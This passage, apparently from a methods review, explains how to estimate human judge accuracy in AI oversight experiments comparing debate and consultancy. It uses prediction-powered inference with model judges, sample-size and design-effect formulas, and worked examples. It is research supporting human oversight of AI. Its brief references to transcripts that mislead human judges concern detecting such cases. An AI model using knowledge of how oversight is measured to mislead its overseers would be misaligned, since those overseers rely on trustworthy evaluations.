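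The bracketed term in the tuned formula is also a control variate, a quantity that averages zero and is correlated with the error in an estimate. Subtracting the right multiple of it cancels part of the error. Song and colleagues use this to explain why the weight affects only the variance.

A team may want to estimate human accuracy on these particular 2,200 questions or on all questions of this kind, a distinction from the survey tradition that is easy to overlook in oversight experiments. The formulas above estimate accuracy on all such questions, which is usually what matters when comparing protocols. For the 2,200 questions alone, the tuned interval would be about 5% narrower, because people have already judged a noticeable part of them.

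### If the draw is not random

Suppose the team found the model's mistakes more interesting and sent those items to people at twice the usual rate. Items the model got wrong would then make up 40% of the shared items instead of 25%. The human score is 0.68 higher than the model's on these items, on average, and 0.067 lower on the others. The average difference becomes

0.4 × 0.68 − 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.232

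Plain PPI would report 76% + 23.2%, or about 99%.

The team can repair this in two ways. It can weight each shared item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which brings the correction back to 12 points. Or it can estimate human accuracy separately for the items the model got right and wrong, then combine the two rates in the proportions found among the 2,000 model-only items: 0.76 × 93.3% + 0.24 × 68% = 87.3%. The second repair works because selection depended only on the model's verdict, so the shared items in each group are still a random sample of all items in that group.

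A doubly robust estimator combines both corrections. In large samples, it gives the right answer if either the selection probabilities or the predictions of human accuracy are correct. Song and colleagues point out that standard PPI lacks this property because it assumes that every item had the same chance of getting a human verdict. A team that deliberately oversamples some items should record the probabilities it used.

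Neither repair would help if people abandoned the debates they found confusing and the team never recorded which ones, because the remaining human verdicts would be too favourable even if no model were used. A team also needs a specially designed method if it looks at the first verdicts and then sends more people to the closest comparison. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier answers.

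The estimate can also go wrong if the team uses the shared items to improve the judge. Suppose it rewrites the model's prompt until the bias on the 200 items shrinks from −12 to −8 points, but the bias on other items stays the same. Plain PPI would then give 76% + 8% = 84%, four points lower than before. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their example with house prices it produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. It is safest to freeze the prompt and model version before comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. A team that has to train its judge on the human verdicts can split them into parts and predict each part with a judge trained only on the others.

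### The difference between two protocols

Most oversight experiments compare protocols, so suppose the team also runs consultancy on a separate set of 2,200 items, again with 200 human verdicts. The model judge is right on 55% of the items with human verdicts and 55% of those without. On the 200 items that both judged, both are right on 46%, only the person on 31%, only the model on 9% and neither on 14%, so people are right on 77%.

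The team estimates each protocol separately, with its own correction and weight, and subtracts. Because the items are separate, the two variances add.

| Method | Debate (%) | Consultancy (%) | Gap in points | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model verdicts only | 76.0 | 55.0 | 21.0 | 1.5 |
| Human verdicts only | 87.0 | 77.0 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Plain PPI | 88.0 | 77.0 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Tuned PPI | 87.2 | 77.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

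The best weight for consultancy is only 0.13 because the model predicts human correctness even less well there (ρ² is about 0.03). Tuned PPI barely improves on the human verdicts alone, but it does not double the gap, whereas using the model's verdicts alone does.

Using the same questions in both protocols can reduce the standard error more than power tuning did. Each question then has a human score under debate and another, from a different person, under consultancy, and the team analyses the differences between them. If some questions are hard under both protocols, part of the variation cancels. With a correlation of 0.2 between the two human scores, the standard error of the human-only gap would fall from 3.8 to 3.4 points.

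PPI works on these differences in the same way. For each question, the difference between the model's scores under the two protocols replaces its single score, and the weight comes from the covariance between human and model differences. The standard error must also account for the pairing. Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recomputes the estimate, and resamples whole questions to keep both results for each question together.

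### Why a correction cannot be reused

Collecting 200 human verdicts in each protocol is expensive, so a team might want to measure the judge bias only in debate and apply the same correction to consultancy. That would put human accuracy in consultancy at 55% + 12% = 67%. Plain PPI puts accuracy in debate at 88%, so the gap would be 21 points, the same as with the model's verdicts alone.

Pooling the human verdicts from both protocols does not solve the problem, because it adds the same correction to both and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The average correction of 17 points gives 93% for debate and 72% for consultancy, which are still 21 points apart. Mozer proves that the resulting error equals the difference between the two protocols' separate corrections, here 22 − 12 = 10 points, and that collecting more human verdicts does not reduce it. Mozer studies a randomised trial with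 machine-scored essays, where the treatment changes how students write and therefore how the machine misjudges their essays. A protocol similarly changes what the judge reads.

Borrowing the weight is much safer. As long as the correction comes from consultancy's own shared items, using debate's weight of 0.23 in consultancy would leave the estimate unbiased and raise its standard error only from 2.93 to 2.96 points.

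Teams can also pool data across tasks to make better predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) uses data from all tasks to learn how to convert an AI system's scores into likely human outcomes, but tunes the weight given to these predictions separately for each task. In an oversight experiment with twenty protocols, a team could train one program on the human verdicts from all of them to predict when people tend to be right. Each protocol would still need its own random sample of human verdicts to correct the program's errors.

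### Correcting by error rates

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction based on the test's error rates, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to model judges. Let q₁ be the model's accuracy on items the person got right, and q₀ the share of the person's mistakes on which the model was also wrong. If the model is right on a share p of all items, estimated human accuracy is

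(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the debate example, q₁ is 140/174, or 0.805, and q₀ is 16/26, or 0.615. The denominator, Youden's J, is 0.42, and the estimate is 89.4%. Its standard error is about 7.3 points, three times that of the human verdicts alone, and a simple 95% interval would extend past 100%. Dividing by J multiplies every sampling error by 2.4. Power tuning, by contrast, gives a weak judge less weight, and as J approaches zero, the estimate approaches the human average.

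Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods in theory, in simulations and on real data. For right-or-wrong verdicts in large samples, they proved this order, from most to least precise:

1. Tuned PPI, joint with maximum likelihood and an estimator built to have the smallest possible variance
2. Plain PPI
3. Rogan and Gladen's correction

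In their simulations, tuned PPI typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI did. When the model judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan and Gladen's method gave intervals about ten times as wide as tuned PPI's.

The real data were Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, and the model judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The researchers treated 10% of the votes as known and repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan and Gladen's correction. In some cases, the intervals from uncorrected model verdicts never contained the true win rate.

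The comparison left out the simplest alternative, which is to use only the human votes. Ten per cent of the votes is only 41 to 49 per pair of models. By the textbook formula, those votes would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than tuned PPI's. So the ranking is a good guide to which correction to use, but on these data the model judges seem to have added nothing to the human votes.

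The one real advantage of Rogan and Gladen's method is that a team can measure error rates on one set of items and use them on another where people are right more or less often, as long as the error rates stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan compared it with their own method, which converts a judge's scores into expected human scores. With a J of about 0.44, close to the debate example, Rogan and Gladen's method gave intervals nine times as wide as theirs. But when they changed the share of good answers in the calibration data to 30% or 70%, their own estimates were off by 14 points, while Rogan and Gladen's method stayed within one point of the true value.

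The assumption of constant error rates is hard to defend across protocols. In the example, the model is right on 80% of the items people got right in debate, but only 60% of those they got right in consultancy. Using debate's error rates for consultancy would put human accuracy there at 39% instead of 77%, and the gap between protocols at 50 points. This is far worse than reusing the 12-point correction, because dividing by J magnifies the mismatch. PPI doesn't avoid the problem, since Fiedler proves that using it with calibration data from another system and the weight that would remove the bias gives exactly Rogan and Gladen's formula.

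In Fiedler's results on the mathematics questions, the shared correction went wrong even though the error rates looked similar. The two language models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and their difference in J was not statistically significant. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction estimated the accuracy gap at −8.9 points (interval −15.6 to −3.0). Tuned PPI with separate calibration data for each model estimated it at −0.9 points, and its interval included the true value.

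On the biology questions, tuned PPI estimated a gap of 14.9 points, when the true gap was 4.8. The direction was correct, but the interval excluded the true gap. The judge was so weak that the estimate depended almost entirely on the human-labelled questions. All the intervals came from a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky split is a plausible explanation for the error.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that a judge's raw verdicts rank systems correctly without any human labels if the judge makes right-or-wrong decisions, is better than chance, and has the same error rates for every system. With three or more score levels, a correct ranking is no longer guaranteed. They object that PPI needs new human labels for every system and benchmark, which limits how far it scales. Every new protocol also needs new labels, but the alternative is to assume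 that a judge errs in the same way whatever it reads.

### Confidence scores and filters

A model's verdict of 0 or 1 discards information if the model was more certain about some items than others. Since the answer key is known, a team can replace the verdict with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. PPI remains unbiased even if the model is badly overconfident.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) uses such probabilities to evaluate search engines by estimating the share of relevant results among the top four. With 30 human-labelled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 more queries lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give on their own. Adding only 3,000 queries worked almost as well. In a live search system, the method ranked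 three versions using 100 human labels, and a later test with customers confirmed the order. But Divekar does not compare probabilities with yes-or-no verdicts, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the probabilities.

In the debate example, the gain would probably be modest. Suppose the model's confidence splits the shared items into four groups:

| Model's verdict | Items | Person right |
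|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 90 | 88 |
| Right, hesitant | 60 | 52 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 30 | 23 |
| Wrong, confident | 20 | 11 |

Using each group's average human accuracy as the prediction would raise the share of variance explained from 11% to 15% and lower the standard error from 2.26 to 2.21 points. A model's confidence can also be nearly useless, as it was for the overconfident GPT-4-Turbo in the reading experiment.

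When the model gives scores instead of plain verdicts, a single weight assumes that human accuracy rises linearly with the score. Chen and colleagues simulated cases where it did not, and found that tuned PPI still gave valid intervals but was less precise than methods that learned the shape of the relationship. With only 20 items in the smallest group above, such methods would have little data to learn from.

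A model judge may also predict human verdicts well on some items and badly on others. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, propose filtered PPI, which uses the predictions only where they are informative. The estimate is unbiased for any filter fixed in advance, because the same filter applies to the shared and the model-only items. In their example, predictions and outcomes are related positively in one region and negatively in another. The two relationships cancel, so the best weight for ordinary tuned PPI is zero, but a filter that keeps one region still reduces the variance.

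In a hypothetical debate experiment, half the items have short transcripts and half have long ones. The model's verdicts predict people's verdicts on short transcripts, with a covariance of 0.08, but carry no information about them on long ones, where the covariance is zero. The model and the people are each as accurate on long transcripts as on short ones. With plentiful model verdicts, ordinary power tuning would lower the variance of the estimate by 7.5%. Centring the model's scores at zero and dropping the long transcripts from the correction would double the reduction to 15%. The team would still keep the human verdicts on long transcripts, because it wants to estimate human accuracy on all items.

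Finding the right filter is difficult. Xu and Sun show that a team only needs to know whether human accuracy on a given kind of item is above or below average, which takes less data than estimating the accuracy itself. They prove that the ideal filter beats ordinary tuned PPI under fairly mild conditions, but a team has to learn the filter from the same few human verdicts. With 200 verdicts, a team could reasonably try one or two divisions chosen beforehand, such as transcript length or task. Trying many and keeping the one with the narrowest interval would be another form of double-dipping.

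## How many human verdicts are still needed, and where to spend them

If a team uses only people, the number of verdicts it needs depends mainly on how small a difference it wants to detect. For two protocols in which people are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for 80% power at the 5% level is

verdicts per protocol = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the reading experiment by Khan and colleagues, people were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Detecting that 10-point gap takes about 218 verdicts per protocol. If debate reached only 83%, a team would need about 982 per protocol, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed and verdicts also vary more at 83% accuracy than at 88%. With 100 verdicts per protocol, a team would detect the 10-point gap only about 48% of the time.

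These figures assume that the verdicts are independent, which they are not if each person judges many debates.

### What model verdicts save

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how far model verdicts reduce this number. In Kim's two-stage design, a model judges all N items and people judge a random n of them. The team starts from n*, the sample size it would need with people alone, and looks for combinations of n and N that give the same precision. Kim's variance equation can be rearranged to

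n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

where ρ² is the share of the variance in human correctness that the model's verdicts predict. The estimator behind it has the same variance as tuned PPI, so the formula also applies to the combined estimates described above.

Suppose n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 model verdicts, the team needs 65 human ones. Doubling the model verdicts to 4,000 lowers that number by only two, and adding more can never bring it below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60. When ρ² is low, extra model verdicts barely help, even when the team has few of them. For n* = 100 and ρ² = 0.1, going from 200 to 400 model verdicts lowers the human requirement from 95 to 92.

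A ρ² of 0.7 is far above anything seen in debates. The correlation of roughly 0.24 in the COVID-19 debates gives a ρ² of about 0.06, and the invented example with 2,200 debates had a ρ² of 0.11. The table shows how many human verdicts each protocol needs if ρ² is the same in both and model verdicts are unlimited.

| ρ² | 88% against 78% | 83% against 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 218 | 982 |
| 0.06 | 205 | 923 |
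| 0.11 | 194 | 874 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 491 |
| 0.7 | 66 | 295 |

The formula requires a value for ρ², and Kim warns that a pilot study may overestimate it, leaving the main study with too few human verdicts. If a small pilot of 50 shared items shows a correlation of 0.24, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.49, so ρ² could be anywhere from 0 to 0.24. A team that planned on a ρ² of 0.24 would collect 166 verdicts per protocol. If the true value were 0.06, it would need 218, and its power would be about 71% instead of 80%. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or checking the result over a plausible range. For debates, a team could reasonably plan with a ρ² of zero, which requires only 13 more verdicts per protocol than a ρ² of 0.06.

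### The twofold ceiling

Better statistics cannot get around this floor. Dorner and colleagues define the sample efficiency factor as the number of times more human verdicts a team would need for the same precision without the model's. Their Theorem 5 concerns right-or-wrong scores on randomly drawn items. It shows that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight, so the factor can never exceed

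1 / (1 − ρ²)

The theorem covers estimators that see only the scores. A method that also used the content of the items could in principle do better.

Theorem 6 in Dorner and colleagues' paper shows that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the factor at most 2, if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the score being estimated. They had in mind a new AI system that is better than the model grading it. In an oversight experiment, the score being estimated is human accuracy.

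Agreement exceeds human accuracy only if people were wrong on more than half of the items the model got wrong. In the invented debate example, people were right on 34 of the 50 shared items the model got wrong, so agreement is below human accuracy and the twofold ceiling applies. The ceiling also applies to the COVID-19 debates, where people were right 70.1% of the time and the model without a persona agreed with them 67.9% of the time.

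Using the model's probabilities instead of its verdicts does not remove the ceiling. Theorem 10 extends it to graded scores if a similar condition on agreement holds after the scores are rescaled to match observed frequencies. A more general version covers judges that do better than the condition assumes. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the ceiling rises from two to four.

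Dorner and colleagues then measured the best possible factor on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 57 subjects, they graded leading models by comparing their answers with a judge model's. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot answers, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. When the judge Llama-3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of plain answers on MMLU, the factor was consistently higher but still below two for the strongest systems. It slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

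They allow for several exceptions to the twofold ceiling. A judge can save more than half the labels if judging is much easier than the task, if there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge, or if the system being graded is weak. Choosing items more cleverly than at random may also help. For oversight, the most promising exception is a model trained on past human verdicts to recognise transcripts that mislead people. It could escape the ceiling only if people were wrong on more than half of the debates it flagged. That is demanding when people are wrong on only 12% of all debates.

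Teams that report Youden's J for their judge, as Fiedler recommends, can use it to roughly estimate ρ². Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² lies between 4b(1 − b)J² and |J|, where b is human accuracy. In the debate example, b = 0.87 and J = 0.42, so ρ² lies between 0.08 and 0.42, and its actual value is 0.11. The savings in Dorner and colleagues' experiments were also much closer to the lower limit.

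### The best case for debate and consultancy

Khan and colleagues' accuracies imply a tighter ceiling than two. Two judges with different accuracies cannot be right and wrong on exactly the same items, so their correlation cannot be perfect. If the model is less accurate than people, the correlation is highest when people are right on every item the model gets right. In that case,

ρ² = [m / (1 − m)] / [h / (1 − h)]

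where m is the model's accuracy and h is people's. For debate, with 76% and 88%, this gives 0.43. For consultancy, with 54% and 78%, it gives 0.33. Unlimited model verdicts could then reduce the 218 human verdicts per protocol to 138 at best.

The requirement would be as low as 138 only if people made no mistakes on the items the model got right and were right only about half the time on the rest. If people instead get just 5% of the first group wrong, and do enough better on the others to keep their overall accuracy the same, ρ² falls to 0.15 for debate and 0.20 for consultancy, and the requirement rises to 179.

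### Chance in a single human verdict

Human judges make mistakes, partly at random. One reader of a debate may miss a decisive quotation that another notices, and no model can predict which of them the team will recruit. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, separated this random variation between judges from real differences between items. Their estimator combines human ratings of summaries and answers with the automatic scores of the time, such as ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text. It is essentially the method that was named tuned PPI five years later.

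They split the variance of a single human judgement into two parts. One is the variance between items in the average judgement that unlimited people would give. The other is the variance between people judging the same item. If γ is the second part divided by the first, the saving factor is

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the model's correlation with the average judgement of unlimited people, so it can be higher than the correlation with a single person's verdict. The factor is at most (1 + γ)/γ, even when ρ = 1. For ratings of whether an answer was correct, Chaganty and colleagues found a γ of 0.95, so a perfect automatic score could cut the human work by only about half. The actual savings in their study were 7% to 13%.

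For debates, the same limit on a model's ρ² with a single person's verdicts is 1/(1 + γ), the correlation between two people's correctness when they judge the same transcripts. Suppose people are right 96% of the time on half of the debates and 80% on the other half. Overall accuracy is 88%, but the difference in difficulty accounts for only 6% of the variance in single verdicts. Even a model that predicted the exact difficulty of every debate would then save only 6% of the human verdicts.

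A team can estimate this limit before spending anything on a better model judge by having two people judge each of about 100 transcripts. The correlation between the paired verdicts would have a standard error of about 0.1, which is precise enough to rule out very large savings but not to distinguish a limit of 5% from one of 15%.

Apart from such a check, having several people judge the same item is a poor use of verdicts. If two people's correctness correlates at 0.3, collecting two verdicts on each of 100 debates gives an accuracy estimate with 30% more variance than collecting one on each of 200. Repeated verdicts make sense mainly when good questions are scarce.

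Chaganty and colleagues also reduced the noise by asking people to correct a summary instead of rating it from 1 to 3. This lowered γ from 1.00 to 0.36, although each judgement cost about $0.40 instead of $0.15. A debate judge could similarly report a probability for each answer, as Michael and colleagues' judges did. But the average probability judges assign to the correct answer is not their accuracy, so a team that wants to report accuracy still has to count verdicts.

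### Screening saves more than correction

Both hybrid designs reduce human work, and their savings can be compared directly. Suppose a team has 20 protocols, including the baseline. It can have people judge all 20, or it can screen them with model judges and have people judge only the best three and the baseline. It can use PPI in either case.

The totals below are calculations from the formulas above, not experimental results. They assume that people are right 78% of the time with the baseline and 88% with every other protocol they judge, that verdicts are independent, and that model verdicts are unlimited. Confirming three protocols takes 291 verdicts per protocol instead of 218 because of Bonferroni's correction for three tests. The best case for PPI uses the ρ² values of 0.43 and 0.33.

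| Protocols judged by people | People alone | PPI with ρ² = 0.06 | PPI, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, no correction for multiple tests | 4,360 | 4,100 | 2,760 |
| Three and the baseline, corrected | 1,164 | 1,092 | 732 |

Screening cuts the number of human verdicts needed by 73%, while PPI cuts it by 37% at best and by 6% at the correlation seen in the COVID-19 debates. At nine minutes per verdict, screening alone reduces the work from 654 hours to 175. These figures somewhat understate the benefit of screening, because correcting for 19 comparisons would raise the total without a screen to 8,220 verdicts.

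If the model judge were no better than chance, PPI would simply save no human verdicts, but screening would leave the team with accurate figures for three protocols picked at random.

After screening, the team can save more human verdicts by collecting a larger share of them on the baseline than by adding PPI at a ρ² of 0.06. All three comparisons use the baseline, so errors in the baseline figure affect every one of them. Collecting 424 verdicts on the baseline and 192 on each of the other protocols gives the same power with 1,000 verdicts in total. This saves 164 human verdicts without any model verdicts, whereas PPI saved 72. However, it makes the three other protocols harder to tell apart.

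### More verdicts where the model predicts people badly

So far, people have judged a random sample of the items within each protocol. A team can instead divide the items into groups, or strata, and send people more items from the groups where the model's verdicts are less informative. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where ρ² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 human ratings, the team needs at least 94, with 33 from the group that the model predicts well and 61 from the other.

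Kim compares this with a design that needs 195 ratings, but that design takes 150 of them from the group where they are least useful. By Kim's formula, ordinary random sampling would need about 101, so the saving over random sampling in this example is about 7%. Across the cases Kim studied, the largest saving was 12.9%, for groups with ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.1. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it was just over 2%.

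The savings are small because the best sampling rate rises only with the square root of 1 − ρ². In Kim's example, the model leaves 3.5 times as much variance unexplained in one group as in the other, but the best design samples that group less than twice as often. Debates would offer almost no savings. If ρ² were 0.1 for short transcripts and zero for long ones, the best split would save less than 0.1%.

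Dorner and colleagues also looked at stratified PPI (Fisch and colleagues, 2024), which applies PPI separately within each group of items. A judge that is weaker than the graded system overall might still be stronger on some groups, and could then save more than half the labels there. With the 57 MMLU subjects as groups, this seldom happened. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, it saved less than half the labels in every subject. Even when the stronger models judged GPT-4, one saved more than half the labels in only six subjects, and the other in only one.

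Differences in human accuracy are more useful than differences in ρ² for deciding where to spend human verdicts. In the invented debate example, people were right on 93.3% of the debates the model got right and on 68% of those it got wrong. Human verdicts are much less predictable in the second group, so each one adds more information. The best design samples that group at nearly twice the rate of the first, which makes it 38% of the human sample instead of 25%. The team then weights the results back to the true proportions. For the same precision, the example needs 200 verdicts with people alone, about 179 with PPI on a random sample, and about 163 with this design.

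The team has to guess the two accuracies in advance, but a wrong guess does little harm here. If people turned out to be equally accurate in both groups, this method would need about 8% more verdicts than random sampling.

### Sampling by the model's uncertainty

A team can give each item its own probability of human review instead of grouping items. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows that the best probability is proportional to the size of the error the model is expected to make on that item. Weighting reviewed items by the inverse of these probabilities keeps the estimate unbiased even if the expected errors are wrong.

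They tested this on a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US election. A model used age, education, party and other background data to predict whether a respondent approved of a candidate's messaging, and they sampled more answers where its predictions were uncertain. For the same precision, they needed about 25% fewer answers than PPI with random sampling. In a census analysis of age and income, the reduction was over 60%.

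Neither figure is likely to carry over to debates. The survey model was so good that the whole method needed over 70% fewer answers for one candidate, and over 85% fewer for the other, than using no predictions. Income predictions can also be wrong by very different amounts, so the method can focus on the large errors, while a predicted verdict is only ever right or wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) explains why yes-or-no outcomes limit the gain. The more accurate the model is overall, the less its expected error can vary between items, so there is less to gain from choosing which items to label.

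Sampling by uncertainty can also be less efficient than random sampling when the model is overconfident. A debate with a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50 debates if it is chosen, so a single surprising human verdict there moves the estimate a lot. Suppose a model judge is confident on 90% of debates, and the team spends only 30% of its human verdicts on those. If people make mistakes equally often on both kinds of debate, the team needs 2.7 times as many verdicts as with random sampling for the same precision. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in the reading experiment, so its confidence would be a poor basis for choosing which debates people judge.

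Zrnic and Candès reduce this danger by mixing uncertainty-based sampling probabilities with equal ones, half and half by default when they have no earlier data. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) first collect some human labels to estimate where the model makes mistakes, then choose the mixture that should give the lowest variance even if those estimates are somewhat wrong. The worse the estimates, the closer the mixture comes to random sampling. They tested this on three tasks, such as finding misinformation in headlines, in which GPT-4o labelled texts and stated its confidence. Sampling by stated confidence alone often produced wide intervals, while the mixture was essentially never worse than random sampling.

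Learning where the model is wrong uses up human labels. When Angelopoulos and colleagues had no related dataset to learn from, they had the expensive rater label the first 200 items. A debate experiment that needs 218 verdicts per protocol would be almost over by then. In their best result, on Chatbot Arena data, their method reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget, but this is less relevant here because the expensive rater was Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a person. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing items by uncertainty did only slightly better than choosing them at random.

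### The price of a model verdict

The calculations so far treat model verdicts as free. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the best share of items to send to the expensive rater when both raters cost something. For a model whose scores have been converted into predicted human accuracy, their rule becomes

share judged by people = √[c × (1 − ρ²) / ρ²]

where c is the cost of a model verdict divided by that of a human one. With ρ² = 0.11 and a model verdict costing a thousandth as much, people should judge about 9% of the items, or one in eleven. The team would save about 9% of its budget, close to the 11% it would save if model verdicts were free.

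With the same ρ², model verdicts save money only if each costs less than about 3% of a human verdict. At the rates in the COVID-19 study, a session would cost just under $3, so the threshold is eight or nine cents. Having a model read a transcript costs much less than that. But every extra item needs a new debate, and Khan and colleagues' debaters drafted 16 versions of each argument. A team should therefore include the cost of generating the transcripts before deciding that thousands of extra model verdicts are worthwhile.

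### Moving verdicts between protocols

A team can also decide which protocols to collect more human verdicts on as the results come in. Once one of the four protocols in a confirmation stage is clearly behind, further verdicts on it do little to identify the best one.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* tests this idea on rankings of ten language models. In each simulated trial, a platform collected 10,000 preferences between pairs of answers and tried to establish which model was best. It succeeded in 38% of trials when pairs were chosen at random, and in 52% when nine out of ten choices went to pairs that included a model still in contention. Adding the verdicts of a panel of model judges raised the success rate to 74%.

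The simulated preferences came from a reward model, a program trained to score answers as people would, so the panel only had to predict another model. Real people are noisier, so the increase from 52% to 74% would probably be smaller with them. The increase from 38% to 52% did not depend on the judges, so it is the better guide for oversight experiments, although 10,000 preferences are many more verdicts than such an experiment would normally have.

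If a team changes its sampling plan while collecting verdicts, its analysis must account for the change. When the platform sampled the leading models more often, ordinary tuned PPI produced 90% confidence intervals that, for at least one pair of models, almost never contained the true difference. Weighting each preference by the inverse of its chance of selection brought the lowest coverage back to 88%. This correction works only if every pair keeps some chance of selection, so a team that drops a protocol completely can no longer use it.

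The paper also proves that if people's preferences are noisy, this minimum chance must not shrink to zero, however good the model judge is. If it does, the estimate for the neglected pair no longer improves at the normal rate as the experiment grows. A good judge allows a lower minimum. In a second simulation, where some comparisons cost far more than others, a perfect judge cut the cost of the evaluation by 53% with no loss of precision. A judge whose predictions were an equal mixture of perfect and useless ones cut it by 14%, and a useless judge cut it by 0.2%.

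## Confidence intervals when few people do the judging

A human study can be small because it has few verdicts or because few people gave them. Khan and colleagues' test phase had 953 verdicts from at most 21 people. Formulas that treat those verdicts as independent produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. A study with one verdict from each of 30 people avoids that problem, but the usual approximations work badly with so few verdicts, especially when nearly everyone is right.

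### Persons, items and the rest

Suppose 20 people each judge the same 47 debates and are right 88% of the time. A single verdict then has a variance of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.106. Part of this variance comes from the judges, because some are better than others, and part from the debates, because some are easier. The rest has other causes, such as a judge missing a quotation.

The variance shares in the table are assumptions. A 5% share for persons means people's long-run accuracies have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Averaging over the whole study divides each variance component by a different number.

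| Source | Share of a verdict's variance | Divided by | Contribution to the variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 5% | 20 | 0.00026 |
| Items | 6% | 47 | 0.00014 |
| Remainder | 89% | 940 | 0.00010 |

The total variance is 0.0005, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The formula for 940 independent verdicts gives 1.1 points, so its interval would be half as wide as it should be. Differences between people account for the smallest share of the variance in a single verdict, but for more than half of the variance in the average.

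Model verdicts can reduce only the part of the standard error that comes from differences between debates, and only as far as they predict which debates people find hard. They don't help estimate how much people differ, which the study must still do from only 20 people. If a model predicted difficulty perfectly and judged an unlimited number of debates, the standard error would fall from 2.2 to 1.9 points. Having 20 more people judge the same 47 debates would instead lower it to 1.8.

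### The design effect

Survey statisticians express the loss from repeated verdicts as a design effect, the factor by which repetition raises the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of verdicts per person. ICC is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two verdicts by the same person on different items. It equals the share of the variance that comes from differences between people, which is 0.05 in the example.

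With 47 verdicts per judge and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 46 × 0.05 = 3.3, so the roughly 950 verdicts in Khan and colleagues' test phase would estimate average accuracy about as well as 290 independent ones. The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues had 896 sessions from 68 people, or about 13 each. With the same ICC, its design effect would be 1.6 and its verdicts would be equivalent to about 560 independent ones, nearly twice as many as in Khan and colleagues' test phase.

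The true ICC for debate judges could well be higher or lower than 0.05. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) cites a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces, and differences between raters made up 15% of the variance. Right-or-wrong verdicts are cruder than ratings, so a lower figure for debates seems plausible. Even with 20 people giving 47 verdicts each, an ICC estimate of 0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.02, so the design effect could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 5.3.

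A team can lower the ICC by choosing similar judges. Khan and colleagues probably did so when they kept the judges who agreed most with one another. But Judd and colleagues point out that a result from a uniform group does not generalise to a more varied one.

The ICC also determines how many verdicts to collect from each person. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate of average accuracy comes from

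m = √[(cost of recruiting a person / cost of a verdict) × (1 − ICC) / ICC]

If the ICC is 0.05 and costs match the COVID-19 study's, at about $29 per judge and just under $3 per session, collecting about 14 verdicts per judge gives the most precise estimate for a given budget. This is close to the 13 that Rahman and colleagues collected. If the ICC is 0.01, the best number is about 31.

### Letting each person judge every protocol

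The design effect overstates the uncertainty in comparisons between protocols if each person judges all of them. Someone who is unusually good at judging debates is probably good at judging consultancies too, and this general ability cancels when the team subtracts one protocol's accuracy from the other's. Differences between people then add uncertainty only if some people gain more from a protocol than others, and this variation can be tiny. In a worked example in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial for psychologists, general differences between participants made up 29% of the variance, and differences in how they responded to the experimental condition made up less than 0.1%.

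The usual way to do this is to split both the people and the questions in half. One group judges the first half of the questions with debate and the second half with consultancy, and the other group does the reverse. Every person and every question then appears under both protocols, but nobody sees a question twice. Judd and colleagues call this the counterbalanced design.

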